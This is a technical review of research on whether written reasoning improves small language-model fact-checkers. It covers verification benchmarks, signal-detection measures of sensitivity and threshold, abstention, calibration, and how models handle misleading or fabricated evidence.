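The types of error varied by benchmark. On LLM-AggreFact, the most common error was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document (5.3%), and failing to combine evidence was also frequent (4.6%). These percentages appear to be shares of all claims, not of errors. On SciFact, 41.4% of the errors came from excessive caution and 32.8% from mistakes about negation or time.

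Rao and colleagues also turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half with the right answer and half with a plausible wrong one. ThinknCheck scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing, while its twin scored 49.4% and MiniCheck-7B 51.3%. Arithmetic mistakes were the most common kind of error, at 43.2% of the total. Arithmetic is where chain of thought usually helps most, so learning to write rationales evidently did not give ThinknCheck a skill that its training examples hardly covered.

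ThinknCheck-Science, a version trained on a further 614 examples from SciFact and 398 of the mathematical claims, scored 61.0% on the mathematical claims. If the test included those 398 claims, memorising them could by itself have raised the score from 52.2% to about 59%. The extra training also raised scores slightly on other benchmarks, to 79.2% on LLM-AggreFact and from 64.7% to 66.4% on SciFact.

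### ClearCheck

ClearCheck, the verifier that Seo and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 8B, did equally well without a written rationale. Its training data included 57,000 examples from ANLI, a dataset on whether one text follows from another, and 25,200 synthetic claims that take several steps to check. To make the synthetic claims, a language model took a fact from a Wikipedia article, wrote a question about it and answered the question from another article. One fact, for example, was that computers can execute programs, and the question was what a program is. The model repeated this to build a list of linked facts and their sources, then wrote a claim from the list. To make unsupported claims, it removed some sources or changed a detail.

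For every example, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote one response with only the verdict and another with a chain of thought before it. ClearCheck learned to produce both, by minimising the average of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left[-\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(r, y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the document and claim, $y$ is the verdict, and $r$ is the rationale. The trained model can work either way. The table gives macro F1 on ClearFacts, a cleaned set of 1,590 items from Seo and colleagues.

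| Training | With rationale | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ClearCheck: both kinds of response, all data | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Both kinds of response, ANLI only | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| Direct answers only, all data | – | 80.9 |
| Both kinds, all data, starting from InternLM2.5-7B | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| MiniCheck-7B | – | 81.2 |

Writing a rationale made no difference to ClearCheck's overall score, and little difference even on the subsets where it should help most. ClearCheck scored 67.9 with a rationale and 69.0 without one on CoverBench, and 84.3 with and 83.9 without on Hover. Seo and colleagues recommend the rationale mainly because it lets people see where the model went wrong.

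Training on rationales seemed to help. The version trained only on direct answers scored 2.9 points lower than ClearCheck, or very roughly 46 fewer correct verdicts. The gap was 2.1 points on the original, uncleaned labels. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be luck.

The synthetic claims also seem to have helped only when combined with rationales. The model trained on all the data without rationales did no better than the one trained only on ANLI with rationales. A model trained only on ANLI with direct answers would settle this, but Seo and colleagues don't report one.

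### How a rationale can improve a direct answer

A model might be trained to check a café's leaflet for evidence that its decaf contains less caffeine than its green tea. The label "supported" provides very little information, and the model can get it right for a bad reason, such as the leaflet and the claim sharing the words "caffeine" and "green tea". A rationale includes the 100 milligrams in ordinary coffee, the 97 per cent that the decaffeination process removes and the 30 milligrams in the tea. To predict these figures, the model has to learn to find them in the leaflet. It uses the same parameters when it answers without a rationale, so its direct answers can improve too.

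The idea is older than ClearCheck. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, explain its answers, and then trained much smaller models on two separate tasks. A tag at the start of the input told the model whether to give the label or the rationale, and training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

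where $\lambda$ sets how much the rationales count. In use, the model gave only the label. Across four datasets, this worked better than training on labels alone. The gains were largest on ANLI, which ClearCheck also trained on, averaging 8% over training on human labels and 13% over training on PaLM's labels.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned three models of up to about 2 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions to examine what small models learn from rationales. They placed the rationale either before or after the answer. A model trained to put the rationale last can stop after answering, so the rationale can help only through training. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

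| Training examples | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |

Wadhwa and colleagues found that all three models they tested did best on all three datasets when trained to write the rationale after the answer. Most of the benefit remained even when the researchers shuffled the rationale's words into nonsense. Keeping only the words that most influenced the answer worked about as well as keeping the full text. The models apparently learned which details connect a question to its answer, and did not need a logical argument to do so.

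That may be enough for much grounded verification, where the main difficulty is often finding the right passage. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* found that most of the checks in ThinknCheck's training data were of this kind. But Wadhwa and colleagues' models were smaller than ClearCheck and answered general-knowledge questions without a document. Nobody has shown that ClearCheck would learn as much from shuffled rationales.

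### Why ThinknCheck's twin did so badly

Seo and colleagues got ClearCheck's two equal scores by using one model in two ways, whereas ThinknCheck and its twin are different models. Rao and colleagues did not report how ThinknCheck does when it answers directly, so their result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from writing rationales and how much from training on them. In the matching comparison for ClearCheck, the model scored 83.8 with a rationale, and the version that learned only direct answers scored 80.9. That gap of 2.9 points is still much smaller than ThinknCheck's 20.6.

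The 1-billion-parameter model's size probably doesn't explain this, since smaller models have learned to check claims without writing out their reasoning. In *MiniCheck*, a 770-million-parameter model scored 74.7% on the original ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact after training on 35,000 examples, none of them from the benchmark. Two models half that size scored about 73%.

The choice of examples matters a great deal, though. The same type of 770-million-parameter model scored only 61.4% after training on all 163,000 ANLI examples. The twin's 57.5% seems to reflect unsuitable training more than the limit of what a small model can do without a rationale.

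The mix of labels is one likely fault. The weights Rao and colleagues used to balance the labels in reinforcement learning imply that about 79% of their examples were supported. Such a mix encourages a model to answer "yes" every time, which gives a balanced accuracy of only 50%. In MiniCheck's two sets of synthetic examples, 42% and 65% of the claims were unsupported, so giving the same answer every time would not have worked. ThinknCheck trained on the same lopsided mix as its twin, but the rationales gave it much more to learn from each example.

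The way the models chose their answers could also have hurt the twin. Rao and colleagues let ThinknCheck pick its words partly at random, and probably used the same setting for the twin. After a rationale the verdict is usually almost certain, so the randomness matters little. A direct answer can be much less certain. Suppose a model gives one verdict a probability of 70% on every claim, and that verdict is right 70% of the time. If the model always returned the likelier verdict, its accuracy would be 70%. If it picks at random according to those probabilities, its accuracy is only

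$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

The numbers are invented, but they show that random choice alone could cost a direct-answer model more than 10 points.

Neither fault explains the twin's balanced accuracy of 21.7% on SciFact. A model that has learned nothing useful should score about 50% by guessing, so a score this low suggests a technical problem. Reversing every verdict would raise the score to 78.3%, well above ThinknCheck's 64.7%. Rao and colleagues instead take the low score as confirmation that reasoning helps a model handle unfamiliar claims.

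Unreadable answers could explain the 21.7% score. If the scoring counts them as errors, a model would score 21.7% if about 57% of its answers were unreadable and the rest were guesses. Something like this seems to have happened in Bergeron and colleagues' tests, which did count badly formatted answers as wrong. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B averaged 35.0% on LLM-AggreFact and scored 14.9% on one of the datasets. Mixed-up labels could also produce a score below 50%.

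MiniCheck-7B's score on SciFact is suspicious as well. Rao and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of exactly 50.0%, which a checker would get by always returning the same verdict. Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of about 89 on their sample of 90 SciFact claims. Zheng and Lee (*Reasoning-CV*, 2025) measured 87.2 on the 300-claim development set, which Rao and colleagues also used.

The different measures can't explain this, because a checker with a balanced accuracy of 50% can't have a macro F1 above 50. The cause may be the evidence each team supplied or how it read MiniCheck's output. Either way, ThinknCheck's reported 14.7-point lead over MiniCheck-7B on SciFact is not credible, because MiniCheck-7B would be far ahead on the other two teams' figures.

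ThinknCheck's score of 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact still shows that a very small model can learn to write rationales and judge claims well. But the rationales probably contributed less than the 20.6-point gap suggests.

### HalluGuard and Reasoning-CV

HalluGuard does depend on writing out its reasoning. Bergeron and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a model that already had a thinking mode, and trained it as follows:

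1. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote about 86,000 web documents in styles such as reports and dialogues, and then made up a claim for each. Half of the claims were supported.
2. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B each judged every claim, with written reasoning. The larger model's response served as the good example and the smaller one's as the bad example.
3. Bergeron and colleagues kept the 75,360 pairs in which the larger model gave the intended label and two other models both preferred its response.
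4. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the good response and to make the bad one less likely, a method called odds ratio preference optimisation.

| Version | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 73.8% |
| HalluGuard, thinking on | 75.7% |
| HalluGuard, thinking off | 67.6% |
| Trained only to imitate the good responses | 48.1% |

HalluGuard scored 1.9 points higher than Qwen3-4B, but nearly all of that gain came from two of the eleven datasets, WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) and ClaimVerify, where it improved by 11.2 and 8.8 points. It scored lower on five others. Training on rationales therefore added little to a model that could already reason.

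HalluGuard scored 8.1 points lower with thinking turned off, while ClearCheck did no worse when it answered directly. The most likely reason is that ClearCheck was trained on both kinds of response, whereas all of HalluGuard's training examples included reasoning. HalluGuard's drop was 21.8 points on RAGTruth and averaged about 7 on the other ten datasets. Bergeron and colleagues don't give a score for its base model, Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, so it isn't clear whether training weakened the model's direct answers or they were already weak.

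The version that only imitated good responses scored below 50%, almost 26 points below the model it started from. Bergeron and colleagues conclude that learning from bad examples is crucial. But badly formatted answers may be responsible here too, because imitating mostly correct responses should not make a model worse than guessing.

Zheng and Lee also used good and bad examples, but had the model write both. They took about 55,000 claims with evidence from Hover, FEVEROUS and HealthVer (claims about COVID-19). GPT-4o, given the correct verdict for each claim, wrote a step-by-step justification. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the 50,011 justifications that ended in the right verdict.

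This model still made two kinds of mistake. It was sometimes too strict, as when it rejected a claim that "many" of a writer's works had gay themes because the document said "some" did. It also contradicted itself, as when it correctly identified Jeffersontown as a suburb of Louisville but three steps later treated that as an error in the claim. The second kind of mistake resembles the reasoning drift that Chungkham and colleagues described.

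In the next stage, Zheng and Lee told the model to argue for each possible verdict and trained it to prefer the argument for the correct one. For example, one claim gave the wrong place of origin for a dog breed. When arguing for "support", the model noted the error in its first step and then ignored it, a lapse that this training should discourage. After two rounds, the average score on Hover rose from 78.5 to 84.3. When the model instead wrote two attempts without an assigned verdict, the score reached only 80.0.

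The table gives macro F1. The first column averages the test sets of the three benchmarks that supplied the training claims.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Training benchmarks | Hover, four-step claims | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, direct answer | 70.9 | 66.4 | 74.6 |
| No training, prompted chain of thought | 67.8 | 64.1 | 73.6 |
| Trained on GPT-4o's justifications | 77.8 | 75.7 | 76.2 |
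| After one round of preferences | 81.2 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| After two rounds of preferences | 82.1 | 83.0 | 77.1 |

As with Gemma, prompting the untrained model to reason lowered its scores, but training it to reason raised them. The final model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, which averaged 77.0 on the training benchmarks. On Hover, it improved on the untrained model more for three-step and four-step claims (about 17 points) than for two-step claims (12 points), as one would expect if writing out the steps helps to combine facts.

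On LLM-AggreFact, which supplied no training claims, the gain was only 2.5 points, and the final model was about level with MiniCheck-7B at 76.6. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from training on the three benchmarks and their labels. Zheng and Lee did not train a version on the same claims with verdicts alone, or test the final model without its reasoning, so their results do not show how much the rationales contributed.

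## Better judgement or a different threshold

A fact-checker's score can change because it has got better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, or only because it now accepts claims more or less readily. Reasoning could cause either change. ThinknCheck rejected too many claims when its rationales were long, and Qwen3 models answered "uncertain" less often with thinking turned on. Neither result by itself shows better judgement.

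### Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy

Suppose checker A accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 70% of unsupported ones, while checker B's rates are both 80%. Each has a balanced accuracy of 80%. Suppose also that each checks 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and flags every claim it rejects for a person to review.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 70 | 80 |
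| False alarms | 90 | 180 |
| All flags | 160 | 260 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 44% | 31% |
| Unsupported claims missed | 30 | 20 |

B catches ten more errors than A but raises 90 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing an error is more than nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. A publisher of medical leaflets would probably choose B, because an editor can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, while a wrong dose can injure someone. A small newsroom with time to follow up only 160 flags would choose A. The choice also depends on the share of claims that are unsupported. If half of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, B would catch 50 more errors and raise 50 more false alarms, so it would be better whenever a missed error was worse than a false alarm.

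Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates the two things that a score mixes. It treats each claim as producing some amount of suspicion, and the checker flags the claim if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, $F$ is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the checker separates the two kinds of claim. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold, and a positive value means the checker is biased towards leaving claims unflagged.

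Checker A has $d' = 1.81$ and $c = 0.38$, while B has $d' = 1.68$ and $c = 0$. So A is slightly better at distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones, although their balanced accuracy is the same. Changing the threshold alone can also lower balanced accuracy substantially. If B's $c$ rose to 1 while its $d'$ stayed the same, B would accept 97% of supported claims but reject only 44% of unsupported ones, and its balanced accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%.

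When a checker gives each claim a score as well as a verdict, researchers can calculate AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. As *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out, two models with the same AUROC can have very different criteria.

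The threshold also depends on the prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and told them how common each kind was. The base models adjusted their answers to this information less than an ideal judge would, and most of the post-trained models adjusted more.

### Does reasoning improve the ranking of claims?

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and AUROC with thinking off and on, using HaluBench. In its six datasets, a model reads a question, a source text and an answer, and decides whether the answer is faithful to the text. The suspicion score was the probability the model gave to the label "FAIL". The last two columns show the share of unfaithful answers that a model catches when the threshold limits false alarms to 1% or 15% of the faithful answers.

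| Model, thinking off → on | Accuracy | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 81.4% → 85.0% | 0.888 → 0.917 | 51.3% → 35.0% | 77.9% → 84.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4% → 85.8% | 0.889 → 0.921 | 51.8% → 39.2% | 77.4% → 84.8% |
| K2-Think | 83.1% → 85.7% | 0.903 → 0.934 | 54.4% → 53.3% | 81.5% → 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (ordinary, prompted to reason) | 81.7% → 83.8% | 0.889 → 0.906 | 51.0% → 32.6% | 76.9% → 79.5% |

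AUROC rose with written reasoning for all four models, so reasoning did more than move the threshold. Comparing the two Qwen models gives a rough test of reasoning training. Their AUROCs were nearly the same when they answered directly (0.888 and 0.889), but with written reasoning the distilled model reached 0.917 and the ordinary one 0.906. The training seems to have helped only when the model wrote its reasoning out.

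Most of the distilled model's gain came from tasks with numbers. Its AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.852 on DROP, where questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and from 0.663 to 0.884 on FinanceBench. It fell slightly on HaluEval and PubMedQA, where the model had already scored about 0.94 without thinking. This is roughly what we would expect from Sprague and colleagues' work on chain of thought.

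Reasoning made the models worse at the strictest threshold, though. On the 1,000 claims in the example above, a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate allows nine false alarms. At that limit, the distilled model would catch 51 of the 100 unsupported claims with thinking off and only 35 with it on. At a 15% limit, which allows 135 false alarms, it would catch 78 with thinking off and 84 with it on.

Chegini and colleagues trace the problem to extreme scores. In a related test on harmful content, a model's estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A stricter threshold can't filter out wrong verdicts if their scores are as extreme as those of right ones. The scores may also leave out useful information, because a model that has just written its conclusion nearly always picks the matching label, even if it expressed doubts earlier. Averaging the scores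 from thinking on and thinking off was a simple remedy. On a set of COVID-19 questions, QwQ caught 26.6% of unfaithful answers with thinking off, 70.6% with it on and 79.2% with the average, all at a 1% false-alarm rate.

In some cases, a large gain in accuracy came mostly from a change in threshold. Lynx-8B is a Llama model trained to detect unfaithful answers. On HaluEval, thinking raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 84.2%, but its AUROC was 0.90 with thinking on or off. With thinking off and a threshold that allowed 15% false alarms, Lynx would have caught 79.6% of the unfaithful answers. HaluEval has equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful answers, so accuracy would have been 82.3%. Changing the threshold without any reasoning would therefore have produced about 9.5 of the 11.4 points gained.

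A model's accuracy can even rise while its judgement gets worse. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models to judge Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, with or without Qwen's reasoning. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 75.8% of the answers correctly without the reasoning and 84.0% with it. But it was also much stricter with the reasoning, accepting 18.8% of the answers instead of 43.0%. The published error rates imply that it accepted 56% of the right answers instead of 91%, and rejected 92% of the wrong ones instead of 71%. The added strictness raised accuracy only because most of the answers were wrong, and balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%.

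Qwen3-8B, by contrast, accepted 57.8% of its own answers when it judged them without the reasoning and 88.0% when it judged them with it. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes make good use of reasoning. Their main example, DeepSeek-V3.1, supports this modestly, since its balanced accuracy rose from about 73% to 76%. These judges read another model's reasoning or their own earlier reasoning, so the results don't show what happens when a judge reasons from scratch.

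### A larger judge that decided less often

Strictness can also make a larger model score worse than a smaller one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. For each claim, the models received the human annotators' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims, and they could not search for more. The correct verdict was "supported" for 105 claims, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45.

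| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, of 300 | 186 | 156 |
| "Not enough information" verdicts | 93 | 151 |
| Other verdicts, right | 153 | 118 |
| Other verdicts, wrong | 50 | 28 |
| Correct on supported claims, of 105 | 72 | 44 |
| Correct on refuted claims, of 105 | 74 | 73 |
| Correct on "not enough information" claims, of 45 | 33 | 38 |

Almost all of the 27-billion-parameter model's shortfall came from supported claims. One such claim was that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't name the men. The smaller model returned "supported" and described the missing names as a minor gap, while the larger one returned "not enough information". The annotators had labelled the claim supported, but the prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the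 larger model arguably followed its instructions better.

Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. Leaving aside the "not enough information" verdicts, the smaller model gave 35 more right verdicts and 22 more wrong ones than the larger model. The larger model is therefore preferable if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. The mix of claims also matters. At these error rates, and without the conflicting claims, the larger model would be more accurate only if more than about 55% of the claims lacked enough evidence.

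When the larger model did decide, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller one. That may reflect better reading, but a stricter threshold alone would normally raise this figure too. In another test, the packets contained only passages written for other claims. The smaller model still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger one decided 21. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models "moved along one scale from deciding often to deciding rarely".

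The researchers ran every model with reasoning turned off, so their study shows how strictness affects a score, not how reasoning does. They also developed the prompt on the smaller model, and a prompt written for the larger one might have narrowed the gap. Size wasn't the only factor, because Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with 30 billion parameters, reached a decision on only 79 claims and got 99 right overall.

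### Wrong figures from company filings

A model that only becomes more cautious should give fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, while a model with better judgement should give fewer wrong answers and more right ones. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) reports both numbers for small models that answered 1,000 questions about the financial filings of 45 American companies. Each question came with three pages, and the model had to give a figure, the page it was on and an exact quotation containing it. For 125 of the questions, the figure wasn't on any of the three pages, and the right response was "not found".

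A program checked whether the quotation appeared on the page and contained the figure. An answer counted as "confident wrong" if it passed these checks but the figure was wrong, for instance because it came from the wrong column. The table shows results first without thinking, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy on 875 answerable questions | Confident wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% → 74.6% | 36 → 16 |
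| gpt-oss-20b (low → high effort) | 74.4% → 80.7% | 112 → 56 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% → 81.3% | 64 → 38 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% → 82.3% | 110 → 61 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% → 54.4% | 105 → 72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.1% → 74.1% | 94 → 37 |

Five of the six models gave more right answers and fewer confident wrong ones, which is a sign of better judgement. The drop in confident wrong answers was statistically significant for every model except Nemotron, where it narrowly missed significance. Asking a model to try again after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but it never reduced the number of confident wrong answers and clearly increased it for four models.

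A limit on output length explains Qwen3.5-9B's drop in accuracy with thinking, which looks like increased caution. The model reached the 8,192-token limit on 180 questions and gave no readable answer to 88 of them. On the 699 answerable questions that it finished, it scored 85.1% with thinking and 84.4% without. The published percentages imply that its accuracy on the other 176 answerable questions fell from about 76% without thinking to 33% with it. So nearly all the loss came from questions on which the model reached the limit, although nobody knows how many of them it would have got right with a higher one.

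The same length limit may account for part of the fall from 36 to 16, since a model that never finishes can't give a confident wrong answer. Nandula doesn't give that count for the finished questions alone. The other models became more accurate, so unfinished answers are unlikely to explain most of their improvement. But thinking made the average output 8 to 67 times as long, so a length limit is a practical concern. The task was also to find a figure rather than judge a claim, though both require careful reading of a supplied document.

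### Questions that have no answer

A fact-checker that can return "not enough information" has to recognise when to decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

One study compared two reasoning models, the R1-distilled Llama 70B and s1.1, with their starting models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models declined to answer unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. Their chains of thought often expressed doubt that their final answers left out. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not make it decline more often, and on one dataset it declined less. Results for o1 were mixed. A small language model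 decided which responses counted as declining, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so the figures are approximate.

The distilled Llama is the model that beat Llama 3.3 70B by 3.6 points on Seo and colleagues' grounded verification test. That test had only two labels, so a model couldn't lose points for giving a verdict when it should have declined. Distillation may well improve verdicts when the evidence is sufficient but make them less reliable when it isn't.

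Newer results are mostly similar. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning models were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others, and the ordinary models showed the opposite pattern. Part of that contrast could come from reasoning models answering more questions correctly. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their chain of thought but kept reasoning. Training that penalised reasoning after that point made them 14.7% better at declining on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%.

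*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable but answer unsolvable ones anyway. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, changed that behaviour with very little intervention. They added a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question gave enough information and abstain otherwise. They also trained the model on a single problem, about a phone call with part of the price missing, until it behaved much the same without the instruction as with it.

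| Qwen3-4B | Declined unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on one problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Li and Gu say the training moves the threshold for committing to an answer, and the formulas above support this. If a refusal counts as a flag, the model with the instruction has $d' \approx 3.2$ and $c \approx 0.9$, and the trained model has $d' \approx 2.9$ and $c \approx 0.4$. The training made the model much more likely to decline, but no better at identifying which questions to decline. The estimate is rough because the 0.6% represents only about two questions.

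*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) proposes that a model should first decide whether a question is answerable, and stop if it isn't. A fact-checker could likewise decide whether it has enough evidence before judging a claim. If a café leaflet gave the caffeine in decaf but not in green tea, the model would stop instead of assuming a figure for the tea. A prompt that emphasizes this step too strongly might produce too many refusals, as happened with the larger Qwen model and the bacon claim.

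### Calibration

Users could set their own threshold if a model were well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested the J1 models, which Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) had fine-tuned to reason and then choose the better of two responses. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for each original model and then for the J1 judge fine-tuned from it. Both benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

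| Starting model | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 17.4 → 21.3 | 18.8 → 26.3 |
| Llama 70B | 13.1 → 7.4 | 14.5 → 15.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 10.8 → 10.5 | 10.7 → 11.3 |

The training made the smallest model's confidence less reliable on both benchmarks. It clearly helped only the largest model, and only on one benchmark. The starting models also explained their choices before stating their confidence, so the table shows the effect of training a judge rather than the effect of writing out the steps.

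Other findings conflict. Chegini and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning improved calibration on average, and Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models were often overconfident and sometimes grew more overconfident as they reasoned further. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) tested small models on problems designed to trap them and reports that their confidence rose faster than their accuracy as they reasoned longer.

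A model's internal state may predict whether its verdict is right better than what it writes does. Radharapu and colleagues trained a simple linear model to make this prediction. On PPE Correctness, it cut the gap for the J1 version of Llama 70B from 7.4 points to 1.8, using about a tenth of the compute needed to ask the judge ten times and count its votes. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark that the linear model had not been trained on, its estimates were too low, and the gap was 14.0 points, compared with 7.8 for the judge's stated confidence.

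## Whether reasoning catches misleading or incomplete evidence

A document may be false, badly sourced or irrelevant, or it may cover only part of a claim. Reasoning could help a model notice these faults, but it could also help the model build a better argument from a bad document and so reach the wrong verdict more often.

False documents matter mainly in verification with search, because in grounded verification the model only judges what the document supports. Partly supported claims are a problem in both settings.

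### Helpful, irrelevant and misleading notes

In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added short notes to 6,828 multiple-choice school questions on subjects from biology to figures of speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading notes for each question. One question was which figure of speech appears in a remark that nobody goes to a certain restaurant any more because it's too crowded. The answer was "paradox", and a misleading note defined a paradox as an exaggeration for emphasis.

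Two small models answered with thinking off and then on. The table gives their accuracy, with the gain from thinking in brackets.

| Notes supplied | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% → 96.2% (+9.9) | 70.1% → 83.1% (+13.0) |
| One helpful | 90.3% → 97.1% (+6.8) | 81.6% → 89.3% (+7.7) |
| One irrelevant | 85.5% → 94.7% (+9.2) | 73.3% → 82.5% (+9.2) |
| One misleading | 76.2% → 79.9% (+3.7) | 69.7% → 71.2% (+1.5) |
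| Two misleading | 74.9% → 77.0% (+2.2) | 63.6% → 62.5% (−1.1) |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8% → 93.0% (+7.3) | 74.4% → 83.3% (+8.9) |

The single-note rows use the first note of each pair. Thinking had more room to help with the second helpful note, where it added 8.4 points for Qwen and 13.2 for Hunyuan.

In tests by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, misleading notes mainly reduced the benefit of thinking. Thinking removed 72% of Qwen's errors when there were no notes, but only 15% when there was one misleading note. Across all 13 combinations of notes and both models, thinking lowered accuracy only once, when Hunyuan received two misleading notes. The researchers conclude that thinking amplifies the damage from misleading information, and Qwen did lose more accuracy to a misleading note with thinking on (16.4 points) than with it off (10.2 points). But Qwen had more accuracy to lose with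 thinking on, because it started from 96.2%.

In the last row, where a correct note accompanied the misleading one, Hunyuan's accuracy rose by 12 points with thinking on but by only 5 with it off. Reasoning seems to help a model resolve a conflict between two texts if one of them is right. However, the notes were only about 35 tokens long, and real search results are much messier. In Usmanova and colleagues' test, poor search results seriously hurt the performance of a far stronger model.

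Several sources also help only if they are independent. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that paraphrased copies of one document often swayed models' conclusions nearly as much as separate documents did. Writing a chain of thought barely changed those conclusions, which suggests that the reasoning mostly justified an initial response.

A wrong answer from another model can be just as hard to correct. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), two of four models adopted such answers slightly less often with step-by-step reasoning and two adopted them more often, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Two annotators read 60 of the stronger models' failures and agreed almost perfectly that the models had cited the relevant evidence but still followed the wrong answer.

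### Fabricated evidence that looks credible

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to deliberately deceptive evidence. GPT-4.1 distorted real news articles into false claims and wrote evidence to support them. Over several rounds, it then reviewed this evidence and removed any conflicts with well-known facts that it found. The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table gives average ratings by Alibaba's Qwen-turbo for the claims that were hardest to recognise as false.

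| Evidence for the false claim | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| First draft | 2.23 | 2.15 |
| After one round of revision | 3.08 | 3.71 |
| After three rounds | 3.36 | 4.05 |

With reasoning on, the model was slightly more sceptical of the crude first draft and much more trusting of the polished versions. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the model to favour coherent evidence over facts it has stored. Tu and colleagues similarly explain why weak models accept too many answers when the reasoning behind those answers is included. In their example, the reasoning began by placing the song "21 Guns" on the wrong Green Day album, and the rest was consistent with that mistake.

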